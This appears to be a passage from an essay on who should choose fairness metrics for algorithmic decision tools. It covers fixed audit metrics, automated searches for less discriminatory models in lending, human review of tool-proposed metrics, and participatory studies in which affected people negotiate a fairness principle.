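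Nobody can therefore select the metric for the audit, automatically or otherwise. The employer may still train the tool on any criterion, and the city sets no passing mark. An employer could complete the audit with a tool whose ratio is 0.63 (the figure for COMPAS if "low risk" counted as selection), but might face a claim under other discrimination laws. Naming a metric prevents the shopping for favourable metrics that Meding and Hagendorff describe. But it also gives a developer a single number to optimise, and a tool can have equal selection rates while making many more mistakes about one group.

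### People set the limits and a program searches

Several proposals divide the work between people and programs. In the simplest, people decide what performance an organisation needs, and a program looks for the least discriminatory model that provides it. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) minimise a disparity, such as the largest gap between groups in false negative rates, subject to hard limits on errors. On consumer finance data, they found that common ways of building models can lead to discrimination that the lender's needs do not require. This is the best evidence for a middle position, because the program finds a less discriminatory model that a lender would probably have missed.

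Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that US law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model. A company defending a model with discriminatory effects would have to show that it had done so. Federal policy has since moved the other way. Under an executive order of April 2025, agencies must give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination.

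The result depends heavily on the limits. A lender that sets the maximum error just above its current model's error leaves the program few alternatives to choose from. Even a limit set in good faith can rule out a good option. If the county limited error to 15 per cent, it would exclude tool B, which has a much smaller gap, because its error is one percentage point too high. For this reason, Weerts and colleagues prefer to show people the available trade-offs before they set a limit. The measured gaps also need checking on new data, since d-hacking occurs in searches for the lowest disparity.

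### A program proposes and people approve

Other proposed tools, such as FairAgent, suggest a metric and let the user replace it. This is a safeguard only if users sometimes reject the suggestion. Weerts and colleagues cite a study in which machine learning practitioners took the output of model explanation tools at face value. They expect practitioners to treat automated fairness tools the same way, especially where a company wants to release a model quickly. They recommend deliberately slowing users down, for example by making them reflect on a choice instead of accepting a default.

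The experiments with FairAgent did not measure whether users notice an unsuitable metric. An organisation could find out by occasionally inserting a bad proposal, such as demographic parity for a medical test where the disease is much more common in one group, and counting how often reviewers reject it. If they rarely do, the program is in effect choosing the metric.

### Affected people agree on a principle

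The remaining approach is to have the people affected choose the principle together. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 18 people who had no AI background and played credit applicants. Each participant first used software that explained eight fairness metrics, then named three favourites, how large a gap they would tolerate, and their reasons. Their preferences differed, and they then met in teams to review the definitions and negotiate a shared choice.

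Luo and colleagues conclude that lay people can express preferences about metrics and negotiate them, which answers the objection that only experts understand the formulas. The study was small, nothing was at stake, and no lender took part, but unlike the ManyFairHPO example, it had real participants.

Some evidence comes from a food charity. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with its donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, who each helped build a model of how to distribute donations. A vote among the models then determined where each donation should go. The researchers reported that this improved the distribution and participants' sense that the process was fair. Everyone involved wanted the food to reach people in need, which made agreement easier than it would be between a county's prosecutors and its defendants. A county that tried the same would also have to invite defendants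 and pay for their time, or the people who attend may be those who already complain the most.
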